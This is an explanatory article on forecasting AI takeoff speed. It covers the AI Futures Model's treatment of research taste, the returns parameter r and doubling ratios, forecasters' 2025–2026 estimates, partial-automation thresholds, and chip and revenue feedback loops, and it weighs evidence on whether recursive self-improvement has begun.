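In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's timelines and takeoff calculations with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. The old method relied on estimates of how many years humans would need between milestones, which Lifland considered its weakest part. The new model instead tracks compute, coding labour and research taste, and calculates the takeoff from them. With Lifland's median inputs, improvements in research taste are no longer enough to make progress accelerate.

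The milestones changed as well. Takeoff now usually starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff using 5 per cent of the company's compute. This requirement is weaker than the one for AI 2027's superhuman coder. The superhuman AI researcher now only has to match the company's best researchers, and no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous.

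### How taste feeds back into research

The new model calculates research effort by multiplying research taste by experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work a company gets done. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which the model treats as mild complements, with a median elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. A fixed supply of chips therefore limits how much extra coding labour can speed up research. The modellers are very unsure where that limit is, and their 90 per cent interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times.

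The AI Futures Project expects research taste to be the main driver of any software intelligence explosion, because taste can keep raising research effort after throughput has stopped growing.

Let T be research taste, X experiment throughput, S software efficiency and Q the stock of all research effort so far. With compute fixed and AI doing all the research, the feedback loop is:

dQ/dt = T · X

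S ∝ Q^(1/β)

T ∝ S^m

The exponent β is how many orders of magnitude the stock must grow to raise software efficiency by one order of magnitude. The exponent m is how many orders of magnitude research effort gains, through better taste, from the same improvement.

In the model's median case, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each tenfold improvement in software therefore multiplies research effort by 1.8, but the next one takes 2.1 times as much work, so each takes about 17 per cent longer than the one before.

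To isolate the effect of taste, hold throughput constant and substitute the second and third equations into the first:

dQ/dt = k · Q^(m/β)

This equation has the same form as the one that described AI 2027's takeoff, but it uses the stock of research effort in place of cumulative human-only years. The ratio m/β therefore corresponds to r, and taste alone makes progress accelerate only if m is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this case a "taste-only singularity" because the equation would then reach infinity in a finite time. At the median values, r is about 0.79.

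Forethought's median exponents look similar: λα, which corresponds to m, is 0.3, and β is 0.25. But Forethought measures software by how many copies of a researcher a company could run, while the AI Futures Model measures it by the training compute it saves. If one doubling of training efficiency were worth two doublings in the number of copies, Forethought's exponents would become 0.6 and 0.5 on the AI Futures scale. Their ratio, r, would still be 1.2, so r is easier to compare between the two models than m or β.

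Forethought's r includes all the cognitive labour that goes into research, whereas m/β leaves out any further gains from coding. Including those gains would put the AI Futures Model's full return to AI labour somewhat above 0.79, though coding adds less as experiment compute becomes scarce.

The AI Futures Project considers the quality of research taste a much more natural unit than the number of parallel workers. It also says its model already includes most of the corrections that Davidson and Houlden applied to r one at a time. Its approach avoids some awkward conversions but requires an estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

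### Estimating m from the human range

The estimate of m starts with how much human researchers differ in their taste in experiments. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, chooses experiments worth 3.7 times as much as those a median researcher chooses. AI 2027's survey gave a similar figure, 3.25. The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, which works out to about 1.5.

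The other part of m is how many standard deviations AI gains as effective compute grows. The AI Futures Project based this on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other metrics. Research taste may not follow the same pattern, because it can take months to find out whether a research decision was good.

An m of 0.248 implies that AI would need about 200 times as much effective compute to go from a median researcher's taste to the best researcher's. If 64 times as much were enough, m would equal β and progress would neither speed up nor slow down. An r of about 2, close to what AI 2027 assumed, would require the same improvement in taste from less than an eightfold increase in effective compute.

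The AI Futures Project attributes most of the large change in its forecast to how fast AI's research taste improves. AI 2027 already included an explicit estimate of the gap between researchers, and the new value of β is fairly favourable to fast progress.

The value of r also depends on how much more the best researchers' experiments are worth than the median researcher's. If they were worth 5.3 times as much, instead of 3.7 times, r would be exactly 1, and the available surveys probably can't rule that out.

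Past the human range, the model extrapolates. A superintelligent AI researcher would be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, three times as far as the best human. If each standard deviation keeps multiplying taste by the same factor, the AI would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's, or 14 times as valuable as the best researcher's.

In a survey of 12 people, researchers near the top differed about as much, per standard deviation, as researchers across the whole upper half. This weakly supports the rule for humans. One reader of the model said he had no idea whether the rule would still hold at nine standard deviations.

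Making taste 14 times better would take about 38,000 times as much effective compute. If all of that came from software, the stock of research effort would have to grow about 28-fold. In AI 2027's central case, cumulative research had to grow only 2.25-fold between the same two milestones. The definitions of the milestones have changed a little, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

The model also assumes that taste improves with effective compute, regardless of how many experiments the AI has learned from. If taste depends on running large experiments, m would be lower than estimated for a company with a fixed supply of chips.

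However, the model defines effective compute as the training compute that present-day methods would need to match a future AI. This is measuring up, the approach that Kokotajlo and Lifland accused Davidson of neglecting. Their r is therefore lower than his even though they had expected this kind of measure to favour a higher one.

### The doubling ratio

The AI Futures Project compares its old and new models using a doubling ratio, b. This is the length of one doubling of the progress multiplier divided by the length of the previous doubling. When b is below 1, the doublings get shorter and progress accelerates.

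The formula for b follows from the growth equation. With throughput constant, the multiplier is proportional to taste, and therefore to S^m. To double the multiplier, software must improve by a factor of 2^(1/m), which is about 16 at the median m. Software's growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β), so by the end of that doubling it has changed by a factor of:

(2^(1/m))^(m−β) = 2^(1−β/m)

The length of a doubling changes by the inverse of this factor. Since r is m/β:

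b = 2^(β/m−1) = 2^(1/r−1)

This formula is simpler than the earlier one for software doublings, 2^(p(1/r−1)), because it applies to doublings of the multiplier. Each doubling of the multiplier takes 1/p doublings of software, so p cancels out.

The AI Futures Project gives b as about 0.7 for the old model, but also says each doubling takes roughly 66 per cent as long as the last. Both figures are consistent with AI 2027's two later values of r, 2.77 and 1.56, which give doubling ratios of 0.64 and 0.78. In the new model's median case, b is about 1.2, so each doubling would take about 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improved.

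The table shows how long the multiplier would take to rise 80-fold, as it does in AI 2027 between the superhuman researcher and superintelligence. Times are multiples of the first doubling time, with r held constant.

| Case | r | b | Time for an 80-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, headline r | 4 | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| AI 2027, b of 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.70 | 3.0 |
| Forethought's median r | 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.8 |
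| Steady progress | 1 | 1 | 6.3 |
| AI Futures Model, median, taste only | 0.79 | 1.21 | 11 |

If the first doubling took three months, the rise would take nine months at AI 2027's doubling ratio of 0.7 and almost three years at the new median. The difference builds up gradually. The second doubling would take about two months at AI 2027's ratio and three and a half at the new median.

The formula never gives a b below 0.5, however high r is. At b = 0.5, an endless series of doublings would take twice as long as the first doubling, so the length of the first doubling limits how fast the whole takeoff can be.

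The results vary widely around the median. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent b is below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as AI 2027. In Forethought's simulation, r starts above 1 in 58 per cent of draws, and in about 25 per cent it is high enough to put b below 0.7. The AI 2027 authors used to assume much higher returns than Forethought. On Lifland's inputs, they now assume somewhat lower returns, though coding would close part of the gap.

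Acceleration is more likely in the model if automation comes early. In 35 per cent of the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, b is lower than AI 2027's. Some inputs make automation more powerful both before and after that milestone, and the AI Futures Project assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste. A low average chance of rapid takeoff is therefore less reassuring if AI automates coding sooner than expected.

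### Why takeoff can still be fast

The doubling ratio describes a company whose chips and coding ability have stopped improving. In the full simulation, the company keeps adding compute, which lets it run more experiments and train larger models with better research taste. Coding automation also continues to help a little.

A small extension of the growth equation shows how much the extra compute could matter. Suppose training compute grows at a constant rate g_C. Taste now depends on the product of training compute and software efficiency. If m is below β, software eventually settles at a growth rate g_S, where better taste exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research:

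g_S = g_C · m / (β − m)

At the model's median parameter values, software would eventually grow 3.7 times as fast as training compute. This figure counts only the effect on taste, not the additional experiments. If m were 0.15 instead of 0.248, software would grow only 0.9 times as fast as compute.

If r is just below 1, software progress would therefore gradually slow down on a fixed supply of chips, but a company that kept buying chips could sustain a high rate of progress. Progress might take years to settle at that rate, so the formula is a poor guide to the first months of a takeoff.

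The model also gives slower takeoffs when they start later. One reader changed an input so that automated coding arrived later, and found that the time from automated coding to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer then delayed automated coding until around the start of 2040 in two ways. In both cases, superintelligence arrived four years and two months after automated coding. The developer thought the main reason was that compute would be growing more slowly by then.

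### The authors' odds

Lifland combined the model's results with his own judgement. In December 2025, he gave these chances of reaching artificial superintelligence after the Automated Coder:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's adjusted view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Less than 3 years | 43 per cent | 60 per cent |

Lifland makes a larger adjustment to the three-year figure, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. AI could help design and produce chips and automate other industries. These changes take longer than software improvements, but he thinks even a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. They matter most when better research taste alone can't sustain acceleration.

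Lifland also expects companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs less experiment compute. He thinks unknown mistakes in the model probably make its takeoffs too fast on average, but the reasons to expect a faster takeoff are, in his view, stronger.

The model also gives a 38 per cent chance that the takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence will be at least as fast as AI 2027's median. Taste alone also produces acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations, but the match is a coincidence. A run can be fast without taste-only acceleration if compute grows quickly or AI provides a large initial speed-up. The chance is higher than the 26 per cent in the table, probably in part because the superhuman coder is a more advanced starting point than the Automated Coder.

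Kokotajlo used his own inputs and, like Lifland, shifted some probability from slower takeoffs to faster ones. But he trusted the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of automated coding. He wanted to look more closely at steps that must happen in sequence, since the model assumes experiment compute is the main bottleneck.

He also expected little new evidence about takeoff within the following year, and thought disagreements over how to model it mattered more than the values of particular inputs. The odds above support his caution, because Lifland's 17-percentage-point adjustment to the three-year figure comes almost entirely from things the model leaves out.

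### Changes in 2026

The model's first revision in 2026 mostly concerned timelines. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Only Kokotajlo changed any takeoff inputs, and his minor changes made his predicted takeoff slightly faster. Both forecasters' dates for AI that matches top human experts at nearly every cognitive task became about a year and a half earlier, so the update mostly changed when takeoff would start.

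METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the growth equation but drops research taste. It assumes that human labour remains the bottleneck on the research tasks AI cannot yet do. These simplifications make the model easier to follow, but it can't be used to test whether better taste would sustain an explosion once humans are no longer needed.

In August, the AI Futures Project made larger changes to how its model handles takeoff. The model had left out the time a company needs to train a new AI with its latest algorithms. It now simulates the training of the company's leading AI, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. When Davidson and Houlden added training time to their model, their results barely changed, but they measured progress over a whole year, and training delays matter most when a takeoff lasts only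 a few months.

In the August update, Lifland also raised his estimates for research taste in response to a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. His estimate of how quickly AI gains taste rose from 2.1 to 2.3, in the model's units, and his estimate of the gap between the best and median researchers rose from 3.7 to 4. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his first set of forecasts to the update, also took the evaluation into account. Kokotajlo left his estimates unchanged because they were already high enough.

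The AI Futures Project did not publish new values of r with these estimates. But m is proportional to the speed at which AI gains taste and to the logarithm of the gap between researchers, so the December calculation can give rough values of r. The table keeps β at 0.315 and assumes nothing else differs between the forecasters.

| Forecaster | Speed of taste improvement | Best researcher compared with median | Implied r | Implied b |
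|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 times | 1.19 | 0.89 |

On this rough calculation, Lifland's taste-only doublings would still get longer, but by 7 per cent each time instead of 20. Halstead's and Kokotajlo's would get shorter, and Kokotajlo's r would be almost the same as Forethought's median. The forecasters may disagree about β or other inputs, so these aren't their official estimates. But the calculation does show that fairly small disagreements about research taste can put r on either side of 1.

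The new evidence is also limited. Halstead reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. If that carries over to real research, AI may already have good taste by the time it can automate coding, which would shorten the first part of takeoff. But it is much harder to verify whether a company has chosen the right next large experiment, and matching experts at one point doesn't show how quickly AI will improve beyond them.

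Lifland still expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because the model omits hardware and economic automation. Halstead dealt with the same omission by limiting how long a simulated takeoff could last. He gave equal chances to limits of two, five and ten years and to no limit. He also gave a 25 per cent chance that steps missing from the model would make takeoff last at least six months. His limits apply to the period between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts, which is a less demanding endpoint than superintelligence.

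The AI Futures Project plotted new takeoff distributions in August but did not restate Lifland's one-year and three-year odds in the text, so his figures of 30 and 60 per cent predate these changes. It also clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Government restrictions or a company's decision to slow down could therefore make the actual takeoff longer, even if the model is right about the returns to research.

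## Feedback before research is fully automated

The returns parameter r describes research that AI does alone, but companies are automating research gradually. While people do part of the work, better software increases only AI's part of the research labour, so the feedback is weaker than it would be under full automation.

### How much of the research AI has to do

Let f be the share of research tasks that AI does, N the number of human researchers and S the level of software. Suppose the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, so that doubling the labour on all of AI's tasks multiplies total research labour L by 2^f. AI's labour is proportional to software, as in Forethought's model. Apart from constants, this gives:

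L = N^(1−f) · S^f

If N, f and the supply of chips all stay constant, Forethought's growth equation becomes:

(dS/dt) / S = k · S^(fλα−β)

Progress accelerates if fλα is greater than β. Since r is λα/β, the condition is:

f > 1/r

| Value of r | Share of research AI must do | Each doubling compared with the last, if AI does half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (Forethought's median) | 83 per cent | 7 per cent longer |
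| 1.6 (AI 2027, last gap) | 63 per cent | 3 per cent longer |
| 2.8 (AI 2027, second gap) | 36 per cent | 3 per cent shorter |
| 4 (AI 2027's headline value) | 25 per cent | 5 per cent shorter |

The last column uses Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.3 for p. If r is 1 or less, no AI share of the research is large enough to start acceleration. At Forethought's median r, acceleration can start only once AI does more than five-sixths of the research. At AI 2027's headline r, it could start once AI did a quarter, which would probably happen before the superhuman coder arrived.

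The calculation holds f constant, but companies are raising it. Suppose AI supplies 30 times as much labour on each of its tasks as people would. Giving it another tenth of the tasks then multiplies research labour by 30^0.1, or 1.4, which makes progress about 11 per cent faster. This gain doesn't depend on feedback, so a company that keeps automating more of its research could see progress speed up even if r were well below 1, until it ran out of tasks to automate.

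### The tasks that people keep

The Cobb-Douglas assumption favours acceleration, because it lets AI labour make up for scarce human labour indefinitely. If research tasks are complements, the tasks that people still do eventually limit total research labour. At Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks could raise the total only about sixfold. On 90 per cent of them, the limit would be about 370-fold. In that case, f has to keep rising to sustain acceleration, because growth eventually slows at any fixed f below 100 per cent.

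Benjamin Jones (2025; not the Jones of the growth equation) reaches a related result for research in general in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, making machines 1 per cent better at their tasks speeds up research by 1 per cent multiplied by their share of research spending. That share can never exceed the share of tasks they do, and it falls as they improve, because a growing share of the money goes to the people doing the other tasks. For research labour, AI's share of spending should therefore replace f in the condition above, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

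Tadepalli estimates how fast f is rising from METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The method assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Tadepalli uses the times that skilled people needed for 96 METR test tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Three doublings would leave about 7 per cent of that work and would take 13 months at the pace since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this progress to software and the rest to growing compute.

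These figures produce the capability return of 3.45, above the required 1. But they depend on the assumptions that real research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's tests and that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. The second assumption may be wrong, because choosing the next large experiment might take a person only an afternoon and still be one of the last tasks AI learns.

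The efficiency return is much closer to the threshold. In Tadepalli's central estimate, the compute needed to run AI at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, giving a return of 1.07. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli also warns against reading the 49 per cent of simulations with an explosion as a probability, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence.

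### Feedback through chips and revenue

The feedback discussed so far comes only from AI improving software, but AI can also help design chips, and the revenue it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds these effects to a semi-endogenous growth model. In the model, progress in one research sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

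*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows how to apply this condition to AI, starting with a table of every stock that can grow, including algorithms, training compute, data and the compute for experiments. Each entry gives the percentage by which one stock accumulates faster when another is 1 per cent larger. The condition requires the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, to be above 1. If AI has no effect on the economy, the condition reduces to the one for software alone.

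A simplified example with two sectors shows how growth can become explosive even when software's own r is below 1. Suppose AI does all the software research and a share f_c of chip research, with a constant number of people doing the rest. The company's AI labour is proportional to its software multiplied by the performance of its chips. If r_s and r_c are the returns in the two sectors, growth is explosive when:

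r_s + f_c · r_c > 1

With a software return of 0.8, the software loop alone would fade out. Davidson estimated a return of about five for recent AI chips. If AI does 5 per cent of chip research, this adds 0.25, bringing the total return to 1.05. Each doubling of AI labour then eventually leads to slightly more than one further doubling.

The figure of five may be too high. At three, the total would be 0.95 and growth would slow. But 5 per cent is a very small share, and the example leaves out the benefit of better chips for experiments.

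Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to recent AI progress, with software research fully automated and the same 5 per cent of work automated in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough, which resembles Tadepalli's requirement that f keep rising.

Six years is much longer than AI 2027's takeoff of about one year, though the two endpoints are different. New chips arrive slowly, so the wider loops matter most where software progress alone would have stalled. Because of these loops, a low r is much weaker evidence against an eventual explosion than against a fast one.

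The economic loop already operates inside AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that buys more chips. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that outside investment pays for most of these companies' spending. The loop therefore depends on how much investors expect AI to earn, and it could weaken quickly if those expectations fell.

Companies can also strengthen one another's feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds that shared improvements can make the whole industry's progress self-amplifying even when no single company's is. Progress need not become self-amplifying at any particular level of AI capability. The same model might make it so at one company but not at another that uses AI differently or takes longer to train a successor.

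### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses these values for the three links in today's software loop:

| Link | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency divided by growth in research effort | 1 | Both assumed to triple each year |
| Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit rise in the logarithm of efficiency | 6.5 | Scores of models trained with different amounts of compute |
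| Extra research effort for each point | About 0.09 | A fourfold productivity gain over 16 points |

Their product is about 0.6, short of the required 1. The third number is the least certain because it comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. The calculation spreads this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. It assumes AI gave researchers no benefit at the start of that period, when the evidence was mixed and one influential study found AI slowed programmers down.

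The figure of 9 per cent per point is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range. Staff productivity is also only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, as one estimate of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain for staff would raise research effort by about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

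However, 9 per cent is an average over nearly a year and a half of model releases, and recent models have probably helped more than earlier ones. If the first 12 points doubled researchers' productivity and the last four doubled it again, each of the last four would have added 19 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent threshold. The gain per point is probably rising, according to the paper, which does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

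The paper also suggests estimating the gain from spending using older studies of the trade-off between training a better model and running one for longer. These studies imply that a one-point improvement is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. A doubling of training efficiency would then be worth one to two doublings in the number of copies, and Forethought assumes two.

The effect on total research effort depends on how much of the research budget goes on running AI. For the effect to reach 15 per cent per point, that share would have to be between half and all of the budget. No company publishes this figure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting level, so the share could still be small.

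Even a loop that passes the test may pass it only briefly, which the paper calls a growth spurt. AI will probably be better at improving some parts of its software than others, particularly where it can easily check the results. Suppose two processes each account for half of the compute a company needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times more efficient would make the whole system 1.8 times more efficient, and no further improvement to it could make the system more than twice as efficient as it was at the start.

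Two of the researchers who wrote the paper are similarly cautious in a note for METR (2026). They call the calibration "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether takeoff has already begun

In early 2026, one researcher argued on an online forum that takeoff might already be under way. The researcher assumed that AI had already doubled the speed of research at the most advanced company and that r was 1.6. Both values were high but plausible, and the second was well within the error bars of most of the efficiency estimates. With these values, AI labour in Forethought's online model grows almost 1,000-fold within 12 months and a millionfold within 19. A millionfold increase is equivalent to about six years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024.

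Other forum users questioned how anyone could know that research had doubled in speed. Part of the evidence was an AI model's estimates of how long a colleague's work would have taken without AI, which implied a speed-up of over 30 times on some days. One commenter replied that he used to spend about 2 per cent of his time writing software tests, and a new tool could generate a million of them in a month. Writing those by hand would have taken 400 months, but he would never have bothered, so the tool had made him only about 2 per cent more productive. The researcher later lowered the figure for the best days to about 10 times and guessed that research had sped up by somewhat less than double.

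Another commenter thought that faster research should already have bent METR's time-horizon trend upwards. The researcher answered that the benchmark might be too imprecise to show the change, or that AI's help might have made up for dwindling one-off gains from newer training methods. New research also takes months to reach a finished model, although the commenter noted that this delay would explain the lack of a visible change only if the speed-up had begun recently.

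The most serious objection was that Forethought's model starts from full automation. The researcher considered the model general enough to cover the earlier period too, but the threshold for f, the share of research tasks AI does, shows why the starting point matters. With Forethought's equal weights for labour and compute, AI that did 40 per cent of research tasks 30 times faster would double the pace of progress. But at an r of 1.6, acceleration sustains itself only if AI does at least 63 per cent of the tasks.

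If AI's share stayed at 40 per cent, each doubling of software would take 5 per cent longer than the last, and a millionfold improvement would take about four years. Under full automation, with the same starting speed and the same r, it would take about 16 months, ignoring any ceiling on software. The argument therefore depends on a third assumption, that AI's share of research will soon rise well above the level needed to double the speed of research.

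Later evidence makes the first assumption more plausible. METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration in progress at Anthropic. If half of earlier progress came from compute, and compute kept contributing at the old rate, software must have improved about 2.8 times as fast as before. The forum argument implies a similar average, about 2.6 times, over its first nine months.

But a one-year average for one company can't show why progress sped up. Handing more tasks to AI would speed it up even without self-sustaining feedback, and so would faster growth in compute. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which makes compute a less likely explanation, but the acceleration could still come from either AI doing a rising share of tasks or a high r.

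### Why AI's share of the work is not r

Most published measurements describe how much research work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote short pieces of code for people to copy gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

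Research did not become eight times faster as a result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code. The extra code may also be less valuable than the old code, as with the million software tests.

Spending is a better guide to f, at least in Benjamin Jones's model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of AI use by the company's median researcher. The cost of that use rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about 150 dollars a day in June and roughly 600 in late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If a researcher cost OpenAI 2,000 dollars a day, AI would account for 23 per cent of the combined cost. The 2,000-dollar figure is only an illustration, and the result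 also depends on how OpenAI prices its own computing time.

Anthropic has tried to measure the share directly. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted its research on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the automation.

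Anthropic's figure exceeds 25 per cent, the threshold for acceleration at AI 2027's headline r of 4, but this doesn't show that the company has crossed the threshold. A task that Claude leads still takes some human time, and the threshold is higher if tasks are complements. The figure also doesn't make an r of 4 any more likely, because it concerns only f, while acceleration depends on f multiplied by r. If r were 0.9, progress on fixed compute would still slow down even if Claude led all of the company's research.

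The figure is more useful as a check on how fast f is rising. Tadepalli's assumptions imply that by August AI should have been able to do about 70 per cent of the work that only people could do in February, but the share of work not led by Claude fell by only about a quarter. Putting this slower rate into Tadepalli's formula, with the other inputs unchanged, would cut the capability return from 3.45 to about 0.8, which is too low for an explosion.

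This result is much too rough to replace Tadepalli's estimate. It relies on two measurements six months apart, and Claude may be able to do many tasks that Anthropic does not yet let it lead. Automation also tends to start slowly and then speed up, so the first six months may not predict the next six well. But the comparison suggests that a company may automate its research more slowly than test results imply.

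Estimating r instead requires measuring how much software improves for a given increase in total research effort, including the effort that AI supplies. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the exact growth rate of AI's time horizons would remove almost none of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.
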